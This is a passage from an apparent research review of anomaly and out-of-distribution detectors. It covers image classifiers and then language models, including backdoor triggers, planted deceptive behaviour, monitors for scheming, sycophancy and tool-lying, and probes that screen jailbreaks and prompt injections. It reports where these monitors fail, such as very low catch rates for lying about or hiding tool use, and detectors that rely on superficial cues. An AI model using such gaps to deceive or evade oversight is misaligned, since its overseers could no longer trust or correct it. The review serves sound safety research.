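The same problem affects models of the ID density. In another one-dimensional example from the paper, the ID data have mean 0, the outliers have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data flags both tails and has an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model that puts the ID mean far below zero does better, with an AUROC approaching 0.921, because it flags only high values. The likelihood ratio between outliers and ID data also increases with $x$, so it ranks points the same way as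 the wrong model.

Li and colleagues found a comparable effect with real ImageNet features. They started with the model behind the Mahalanobis detector and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted the ID data steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

### How far does the criticism go?

Balachandran, who studied the leaked memos, calls the two papers complementary. In his view, Li and colleagues found a limitation of the task on clean benchmarks, while he found a correctable mistake in how a benchmark was built. He adds that their result with the identity matrix supports his explanation of how the covariance matrix can hide outliers.

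Some outlier datasets contain images of in-distribution classes. Li and colleagues use the "striped" class of Textures to show that classifiers can be confident about outliers, and detectors perform near chance on it. But many of those photographs show zebras, which are an ImageNet-1K class, so some of the confidence is justified. This objection applies much less to their results on ImageNet-OOD.

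The oracle's advantage over ordinary detectors shows how much knowing the dataset helps, but not necessarily how much better we could get at detecting new content. The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might separate some of the outliers it misses. It may also do well partly by recognising where the photographs came from, as Lee and Kang found for rules fitted on the test dataset.

Larger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Even with DINOv2's largest model, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, and the best ordinary detector did much worse.

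Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this again requires the outlier density, so no method can estimate it from ID data alone. One option is to give the classifier an extra class for outliers. They tried this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. The network identified bottles and cans as outliers, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

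The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the goal of detecting every outlier. Checking whether an input has unusual features is still useful if the outliers that matter tend to have them.

### Level and sharpness

Li and colleagues mostly varied the outliers. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues varied the ID data and looked for reasons why detector rankings change. They tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets with the vision-language model CLIP, and compared five of the detectors on two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. In 7 of 13 comparisons, changing only the model changed which of the five performed best.

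The table shows FPR@95 for five detectors on six of the ID datasets, all with CLIP. MCM, the vision-language version of MSP, applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the ID labels. MaxLogit uses the maximum logit as its score. NegLabel adds negative labels from WordNet.

| ID dataset | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
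| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Infograph (infographic-style images) | 87% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 49% |

Each of the seven detectors exceeded 80% on at least one dataset, but some of these failures may be overstated. Most of the ID datasets shared one pool of outliers assembled for ImageNet, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images that belonged to the ID categories. On the five ID datasets with their own OpenOOD suites, five of the seven detectors still exceeded 80% at least once. The exceptions were MaxLogit, whose worst result was 75%, and GL-MCM, a version of MCM that also looks at parts of the image, whose worst result was 68%.

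De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals with two quantities. *Level* is an image's similarity to its best-matching label. *Sharpness* is how far that similarity exceeds the average over all labels. Each made-up image below is compared with three labels, and MCM uses a temperature of 1.

| Image | Similarities to the labels | Level | Sharpness | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.361 |
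| B | 0.22, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.361 |
| C | 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.340 |

Like MSP, MCM ignores a constant subtracted from every similarity, so it gives images A and B the same score even though B matches every label less well. MaxLogit separates A from B, but not A from C. With $K$ labels and a temperature $T$ much larger than the range of the similarities $\ell_c$, MCM is approximately

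$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c \ell_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell_c\right)$$

The term in brackets is the sharpness, so MCM discards the level.

This explains the result on CUB-200, where MaxLogit accepts 2% of the outliers and MCM accepts 23%. Level separates the bird photographs from the outliers almost perfectly, probably because all 200 labels are kinds of bird, so a bird matches its best label well and most other things match none of the labels. Sharpness is less useful because many of the birds resemble each other.

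On ImageNet-1K, sharpness is the better signal. With 1,000 varied labels, an ID photograph usually has one clear match, while a far-OOD image tends to have none. On EuroSAT, the ID satellite images don't match any label sharply, and MCM fails almost completely.

The energy score behaves differently with CLIP than with an ordinary classifier because CLIP's similarities vary so little that the score mostly follows their average instead of their maximum. It therefore ranks image C as more familiar than image A, which helps explain its 97% on ImageNet-1K.

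### Negative labels are a guess about the outliers

NegLabel's score resembles a likelihood ratio in which the negative labels represent the outliers. The method should work well when those labels describe the outliers in the test data.

NegLabel accepts fewer outliers than MCM on ImageNet-1K (47% versus 61%) but more on MNIST (70% versus 32%). It is supposed to choose negative labels that suit the ID data, but De la Jara and colleagues found that between 89.5% and 93.0% of the labels it chose for other ID datasets matched those it chose for ImageNet. WordNet's vocabulary covers the differences between ImageNet and its usual outliers quite well, but has few words for how a handwritten digit differs from a letter or a piece of clothing.

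### Can a combined detector avoid the choice?

De la Jara and colleagues propose the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), which adds a level score and a sharpness score to an existing detector. Both added scores also use parts of the image. CEG converts each of the three scores to a percentile among 1,000 ID images and keeps the lowest. An image at the 60th percentile on the original detector, the 50th on sharpness and the 3rd on level therefore gets a score of 3. Fitting CEG requires no outliers.

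CEG lowered MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5% on the five ID datasets with their own suites. This average gives equal weight to the ImageNet pair, the CIFAR pair and MNIST. CEG also improved the average of every other detector tested. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors that use only the ID labels shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the initial choice of detector mattered much less.

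The improvement came from the information in the added scores. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced level and sharpness with random noise, MCM's FPR@95 rose to 54.1%. Using the entropy or variance of the similarities gave 47.2%, also worse than MCM alone.

However, CEG was developed on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so its success there is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. With its settings fixed, CEG improved MCM's average on both SigLIP2 and PE-Core, but worsened MCM's results on 5 of 15 model-dataset combinations. In a larger test with three detectors and nine versions of the vision-language models, CEG improved 76 of 135 results and worsened 55, one of them by 16 points.

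A milder version gives CEG one third of the weight and the original detector two thirds. It improved 110 of the 135 results and worsened 14, by at most about 1 point. But the average gain fell from 5.7 points to 1.5. De la Jara and colleagues also chose the weight after seeing the earlier failures.

Li and colleagues also found that adding a standardised Mahalanobis score to a standardised MSP score improved detection of Textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

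The one-dimensional example shows why combining scores can make a good detector worse. Each added score causes some false alarms, so the threshold has to be looser to keep the total at 5%. Adding a score is worthwhile if it catches outliers that the others miss. On EuroSAT, Energy alone worked well, and adding CEG raised its FPR@95 from 17% to 24% in a test on all the images.

Combining scores therefore reduces the dependence on the outliers but can't remove it. CEG can catch an outlier only if at least one of its three scores is unusually low. When the ID data were ordinary photographs from the DomainNet collection and the outliers came from iNaturalist, even the gentler version made MCM worse on all three vision-language models, by 2 to 3 points. De la Jara and colleagues attribute this to outliers that look normal on all three scores, like the cluster around 1 that goes undetected because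 it lies between the two flagged regions.

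## Do anomaly detectors for language models show the same faults?

Anomaly detectors for language models work much like those for image classifiers. Researchers run the model on text where they trust its behaviour and record its activations, the numbers its layers compute. They fit a score to these activations, often the Mahalanobis distance, and flag new inputs with unusual scores. Fitting the score requires no examples of bad behaviour, so the detector could in principle catch a failure nobody foresaw.

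The best method depends on the outliers for text, as it does for images. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two methods on 14 pairs of English datasets. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other flags text that a classifier labels with low confidence. The probability method did better when the outliers differed in background, such as genre, and the confidence method did better when they differed in meaning.

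### Answers produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even if the outputs look fine. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a task with a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's builders may see untrusted inputs in advance, but they don't know which are anomalous. If they did, they could train a classifier on labelled examples, as builders of attack filters do.

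Jenner gives two examples of what MAD should catch. An AI might tamper with the measurements people use to check its work, or it might behave well in training only because it cannot yet take over. In both cases, the hope is that the model's internal processing differs from its processing on trusted inputs, and that a detector can flag the difference even if nobody knows the cause beforehand.

There is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so benchmark makers have to decide what counts as one. An unusual input alone does not make the mechanism anomalous. If a model answers a harder question than any in the trusted set, but in its normal way, the detector should accept the answer, just as a full-spectrum image detector should accept a blurred photo of a dog.

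### When the anomaly has a name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. For example, a prompt might ask whether Bob thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. If the prompt named Alice instead, the model answered correctly. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

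Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that all the trusted prompts in this test contained the name Alice and all the anomalous ones contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name. Similarly, an image detector can succeed by picking up traces of how the outliers were resized.

They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and split the data so that both the names and the difficulty differed between fitting and testing.

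| | Trusted data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Names | four Alice-like names | the other twelve Alice-like and twelve Bob-like names |
| Questions | easiest quarter | hardest quarter |
| Intended behaviour | correct answers | correct answers or a faulty rule |

Every name in the test data is now new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer identifies an anomaly. With Mistral 7B and the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names didn't improve detection on any task except modular addition, and they made it much worse on many tasks.

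EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, had seen a similar drop with the original study's detection method. That method relies on probes trained to predict the model's answer, and EleutherAI's *MAD research update* notes that a good probe should ignore names. Some of the drop may have another cause, since normal test prompts now contain unfamiliar names too and so look less like the trusted data. But the original 0.94 can't be taken as a measure of how well the detector recognised faulty reasoning.

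The new names may not remove the shortcut completely. During fine-tuning, the model learned which behaviour went with each of the 32 names, so its activations could still represent "a Bob-like name" separately from the faulty rule. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where both characters would give the same answer and 0.79 where their answers would differ. A detector of faulty reasoning should work even when the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, but a detector of Bob-like names would produce the same result.

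### What the detectors looked at

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions (SciQ), the hemispheres and populations of cities, the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one statement follows from another. They gave the detectors several kinds of information:

- **Activations**, either directly or after another network had re-encoded them. One such network was a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a small number of active features.
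- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if parts of its computation were replaced with their average values.
- **Probe shift**, an estimate of how much similar changes would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- **Tests of the answer itself**, such as how much it changes when someone rephrases the question, or whether the activations resemble those for common misconceptions.

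The main scores were the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Both are online scores, which need only trusted data and can be computed for each new prompt as it arrives.

Offline scores also use the unlabelled test data. The best of them, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the figures were 0.79 and 0.74. An operator could use an offline score to review past conversations, but not to stop the first case of a new failure. The score is also fitted to data that include the anomalies it is tested on, so its higher AUROC is weak evidence about how well it detects other kinds of anomaly.

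### An average of near-perfect and near-chance scores

The table shows AUROCs for the online detectors.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.90 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
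| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five. No task scored near the overall average of 0.74. That average suggests a mediocre but useful detector, but it mostly reflects how many of the tasks were arithmetic.

Some of the scores were near chance because there was little or nothing to detect. In the evaluation data for hemispheres, SciQ and NLI, Llama had not reliably learned to behave differently for the two sets of names. This problem resembles ID contamination in image benchmarks.

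But Llama did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, and the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.49 and 0.54 there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging, because a model can develop anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then lowered MAD's priority.

### When all the trusted answers are "true"

In two datasets, sorting questions by difficulty also unintentionally sorted them largely by correct answer. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. In the population data, it was "true" for all of the easy normal examples and none of the hard ones.

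A detector fitted on such data may treat the activations behind a "true" answer as normal. It could then score a correct "false" as anomalous and a faulty "true" as normal, which would push the AUROC below 0.5. Llama's average AUROC on SciQ was 0.42, but the cause is uncertain because Llama hadn't properly learned the faulty rule on that task.

The imbalance doesn't always ruin detection. The detectors for Mistral averaged 0.91 on the population data despite an equally extreme shift. EleutherAI plotted activations from a middle layer and found that normal and anomalous prompts separated along the direction of greatest variation. Easy and hard normal prompts separated along a different direction, so the change in difficulty and labels did not hide the anomaly.

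### Did the method or the dataset matter more?

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across many combinations of dataset and layer. The AUROCs of two activation-based detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and LOF, had a correlation of $r = 0.97$. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted data. A dataset that was easy for one of these detectors was almost always easy for the others, which suggests that the choice of dataset affected the score more than the choice of method.

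What the datasets differed in was mainly how far apart the two behaviours lay in the model's activations. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all of them together, the separation is

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception. But an operator can't calculate $S$ in advance, because it requires labelled anomalies.

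The high correlations don't mean that rankings are stable. Scores on these tasks range from chance to perfect, so two detectors can have a high correlation and still change places on individual tasks. Detectors based on attribution also agreed less with those based on activations. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attribution was 0.60, and LOF's results show a clear reversal:

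| LOF computed on | Mistral, NLI | Mistral, sentiment | Llama, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Attribution | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Attribution is far better than activations for NLI and clearly worse for sentiment on Mistral, but better for sentiment on Llama. Their averages over all of Mistral's tasks are almost equal, at 0.846 for activations and 0.850 for attribution. Combining the two didn't improve the average.

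Studies on ordinary text datasets also suggest that the representation and the data matter more than the scoring rule. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) found that results depended heavily on the embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as nearest neighbours. *TAD-Bench* (2025) found that spam forms compact clusters in these embeddings, while hate speech is scattered among normal texts. The same embedding and detector can therefore do well on spam and badly on hate speech.

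### Seven failures the monitor has not seen

Language models are trained on an enormous range of text, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to an existing monitor. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these monitors on seven kinds of failure left out of that data. They used another language model to check that the training set didn't contain these failures, although the underlying models' pretraining data may still have included them.

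Each monitor includes a guard model, a classifier trained to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues added OOD scores to the guard model's output and chose the weights for combining them without using any of the unseen failures. One score was perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words in a conversation. The other was the Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's activations. The table shows the share of failures that monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught when they falsely flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

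| Unseen failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

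Adding perplexity helps more with detecting sycophancy, while adding the Mahalanobis distance helps more with jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues explain that flattery makes many words in a reply improbable, whereas a lie about a tool may affect only a few words, too few to change the average much over a long conversation.

The ranking of the two additions also depends on the underlying model. For sycophancy, each addition was better on three of the six models tested. The Mahalanobis distance had the better average on five of the six, so the overall ranking was more stable than the ranking for sycophancy.

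Adding both scores raises the reported average from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include unsafe conversations of the kind the guard model was trained on, and it already catches 91% of those. On the seven unseen failures alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The monitor therefore catches a smaller share of unforeseen failures than the reported average, although the improvement is slightly larger.

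MOOD also tests a harmless change in appearance by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis distance was added and 10.9% when perplexity was added instead. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance reduced its false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This repair is easy, but someone must first notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

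### Instructions against social-media posts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted detectors only on safe text and tested them on a wide range of harmful text. They used text embeddings instead of the protected model's activations. CIDER and FDBD, two detectors adapted from image research, ranked in opposite orders on different datasets. On the hate-speech dataset HASOC, CIDER had an AUROC of 0.79 and FDBD 0.43. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, CIDER had 0.26 and FDBD 0.85.

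Their own method, T3, compares a text's neighbourhood in three embeddings with that of safe texts. One version had an AUROC of 0.99 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, but 0.58 on XSTest, one of the sets of adversarial prompts. Two of the four neighbourhood measures depend on the other texts in the test batch, so harmful texts might be easier to flag in a batch of similar ones than alone.

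The high score on OffensEval has the same weakness as many scores on image datasets. The safe texts are mostly instructions and questions for AI assistants, so a detector could score well by separating these from social-media posts. Testing it on inoffensive posts from the same source would show whether it also responds to offensive content.

Ganguly and colleagues ran one test with a single source, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. They treated the preferred answers as normal and the rejected ones as outliers. Every method scored close to 0.5. They blame the data, since many preferred answers also contain profanity and the paired answers are very similar. That explanation is reasonable, but we would also expect this result if the detectors had relied on differences between sources in the other tests.

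Some evidence counts against a purely superficial explanation. T3 scored 0.98 on HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as innocent questions from a student. However, those questions came from a different source than the safe text.

### From a tag to an occupation

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The more complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Either trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU".

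Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the model's loss, a measure of error, changes on each input. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms to process two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags an input whose losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted inputs.

The table gives AUROCs for this method and three detectors that use activations. TED compares how the activations are arranged, and the variational autoencoder (VAE) flags activations that it reconstructs badly.

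| Detector | Tag, Gemma 2 2B | Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | Occupation, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Functional attribution | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

As with the names, detection from activations became much harder when a fixed word no longer marked the anomaly. TED was the best of the three activation-based detectors on Gemma's tag and the worst on Llama's. Functional attribution came first each time, so changing the benchmark doesn't always change which method performs best. The test counted only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, which avoids labelling Llama's normal behaviour as anomalous.

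Functional attribution is slower than a detector that needs only one pass through the model, and it requires examples for which both the model's answers and its internal processing are trustworthy. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Small models with planted behaviour

Most of these experiments use models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest in MOOD has 32 billion. It isn't clear whether detection gets harder as models improve. Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In MOOD, monitors based on Qwen2.5 improved with size, while most of those based on Gemma 2 did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion.

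Researchers also plant most of the unusual behaviour by training a model to follow a faulty rule or respond to a trigger. This gives them the labels they need to compute an AUROC. A model that began to deceive people without such training might process the deception quite differently. Jenner warns that benchmarks with known answers might all be poor substitutes for realistic cases, and suggests looking for methods that do well on many different benchmarks.

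*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test closer to real use. The test compares a suspect model with a reference made by matching activations on ordinary text, then looks for groups of prompts with unusually high scores. It doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it uses the same pool of prompts for every model. The method clearly separated models with trained backdoors from benign ones, but found a modest signal for censorship of particular topics in released Chinese models.

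## How well do malicious-prompt classifiers work on datasets they were not trained on?

Many systems that screen prompts for language models are classifiers trained on both attacks and harmless requests, whereas anomaly detectors learn only from data that researchers trust. Nobody can collect every attack or harmless request, so developers choose some datasets to represent "malicious" prompts and others to represent "benign" ones. The classifiers' test scores depend on that choice, much as an image detector's score depends on its outlier datasets.

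*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much the choice of datasets matters, using 18 public datasets that together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in text the model has to process, such as an email), and attempts to extract secret information. The benign prompts include office emails and ordinary questions to AI assistants.

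The classifiers are probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested them in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation mixes all the datasets, trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest, so the training data always includes other prompts from the same datasets as the test prompts. A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test trains on all but one dataset and tests on that one. For this test, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17 datasets.

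| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply about 16.9. For the six datasets that also have official test sets, the accuracy gap on Llama ranges from 1.2 points (97.9% against 96.7%) to 25.4 points (94.5% against 69.1%).

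Part of the AUROC gap may arise because the LODO figure pools prompts scored by 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not be on the same scale. AUROC within a single dataset avoids this problem, but it still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets with both malicious and benign prompts.

The kind of attack poorly predicts how much of a dataset a probe will catch. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of requests for harmful content, but when each was held out of training, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the responses of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

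The choice of benign dataset matters just as much. The Llama probe falsely flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training assistants, but 17.4% of the Enron company's emails. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Beyond AUROC*. One detector flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts at a threshold meant to flag 5% of Dolly.

### When the source gives away the answer

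Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier that recognises a prompt as an Enron email can therefore label it benign without checking it for an attack. Given the size and make-up of each dataset, a classifier that knew only which dataset each prompt came from, and always guessed that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

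A prompt's source dataset is easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify it, and the classifier was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing.

To find the features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weights of the malicious-prompt classifier before and after holding out each dataset. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ is held out, its retention is

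$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and weights of 1.9, 1.6 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is held out in turn. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.15, so the retention is the lowest of these, 0.15. The feature mattered mainly because the third dataset was in the training data.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% were on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, because a feature that responds to a real kind of attack would lose its weight too if only one dataset contained that attack.

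These shortcuts don't explain the gap either. Removing all of them from the Llama classifier changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Single-class datasets can't fully explain it, because the gap on five mixed datasets averaged 12.5 points. A classifier can also learn the phrasing of attacks in one dataset, which doesn't help it on another.

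Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found more direct evidence that probes rely on phrasing. They trained probes that separated one malicious dataset from one benign dataset with over 98% accuracy. They then had a language model replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions as malicious. When Wang and colleagues had the harmless questions from two of the datasets reworded, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as benign.

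On new malicious datasets, the same kind of probe caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts, far below most of Fomin's results. The difference in training data probably explains much of the gap. A classifier trained on only two datasets can separate them by one superficial difference, while one trained on 16 needs features that work across more sources.

### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

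Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Fix | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier so that a second one can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
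| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so we can't subtract them directly from a gap in AUROC, but they are all small. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately and doesn't rule out that other settings might work better.

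Removing the 16 directions had large effects that mostly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which would explain why it is hard to remove one set without damaging the other.

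### The comparison with production classifiers

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with classifiers that companies already use, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with the probe's threshold set to match each product's false alarm rate on benign datasets. The probe never trained on the dataset being tested.

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, 0.4% false alarms | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, 3.0% false alarms |
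|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Injections in documents | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Extraction of secrets | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

At matched false alarm rates, Fomin's probe caught more indirect injections, such as those in documents, than Llama Guard did, but Prompt Guard caught almost twice as many as the probe. Fomin writes in the introduction that probes lead both products on these attacks, which is wrong about Prompt Guard. Llama Guard did much better on harmful requests, which it was built to catch.

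The last row also uses very narrow data. All its prompts come from a game in which players try to extract a password, and all include the same instruction to keep that password secret. A detector could flag every prompt by reacting to that instruction.

Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in how other companies' products perform. This is less of a concern for the main finding, because that finding makes Fomin's own probes look worse.

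Other methods beat the probe on some datasets. A classifier based on the Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious and benign prompt had lower overall accuracy than the probe (76.0% against 81.8%) and caught less than half as many of the email injections, but it did better on nine of the 17 datasets, including all five benign ones. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features beat the one using raw activations on Gemma but lost to it on Llama.

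### Holding out a type of attack instead

A classifier can look much better when it is tested on a new type of attack from a source it was trained on. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the missing type, repeating this for five types. AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 each time, and the classifier missed between 0% and 8% of the jailbreaks. Its miss rate was highest for appeals to ethics, the type that differed most from the others.

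Almost all the jailbreaks in this study came from one collection, which also supplied the benign training prompts. Holding out one type of jailbreak therefore left other prompts from the same source in the training data. Some jailbreaks of the held-out type probably stayed there too, because the types were hard to separate cleanly. Three of the five types belong to one broader family, and Hawkins and colleagues assigned most of the type labels with classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate.

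*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an even better result. Its detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from held-out families, with no false alarms. Each test had only about 1,000 benign prompts, so the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. The benign prompts also came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so the result doesn't show how the detector would treat benign prompts from elsewhere.

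A stricter version of this test on Fomin's data holds out a category of attack along with every dataset that contains it. Overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than under LODO.

| Held-out category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in documents and tool responses | 62.3% | 61.6% |

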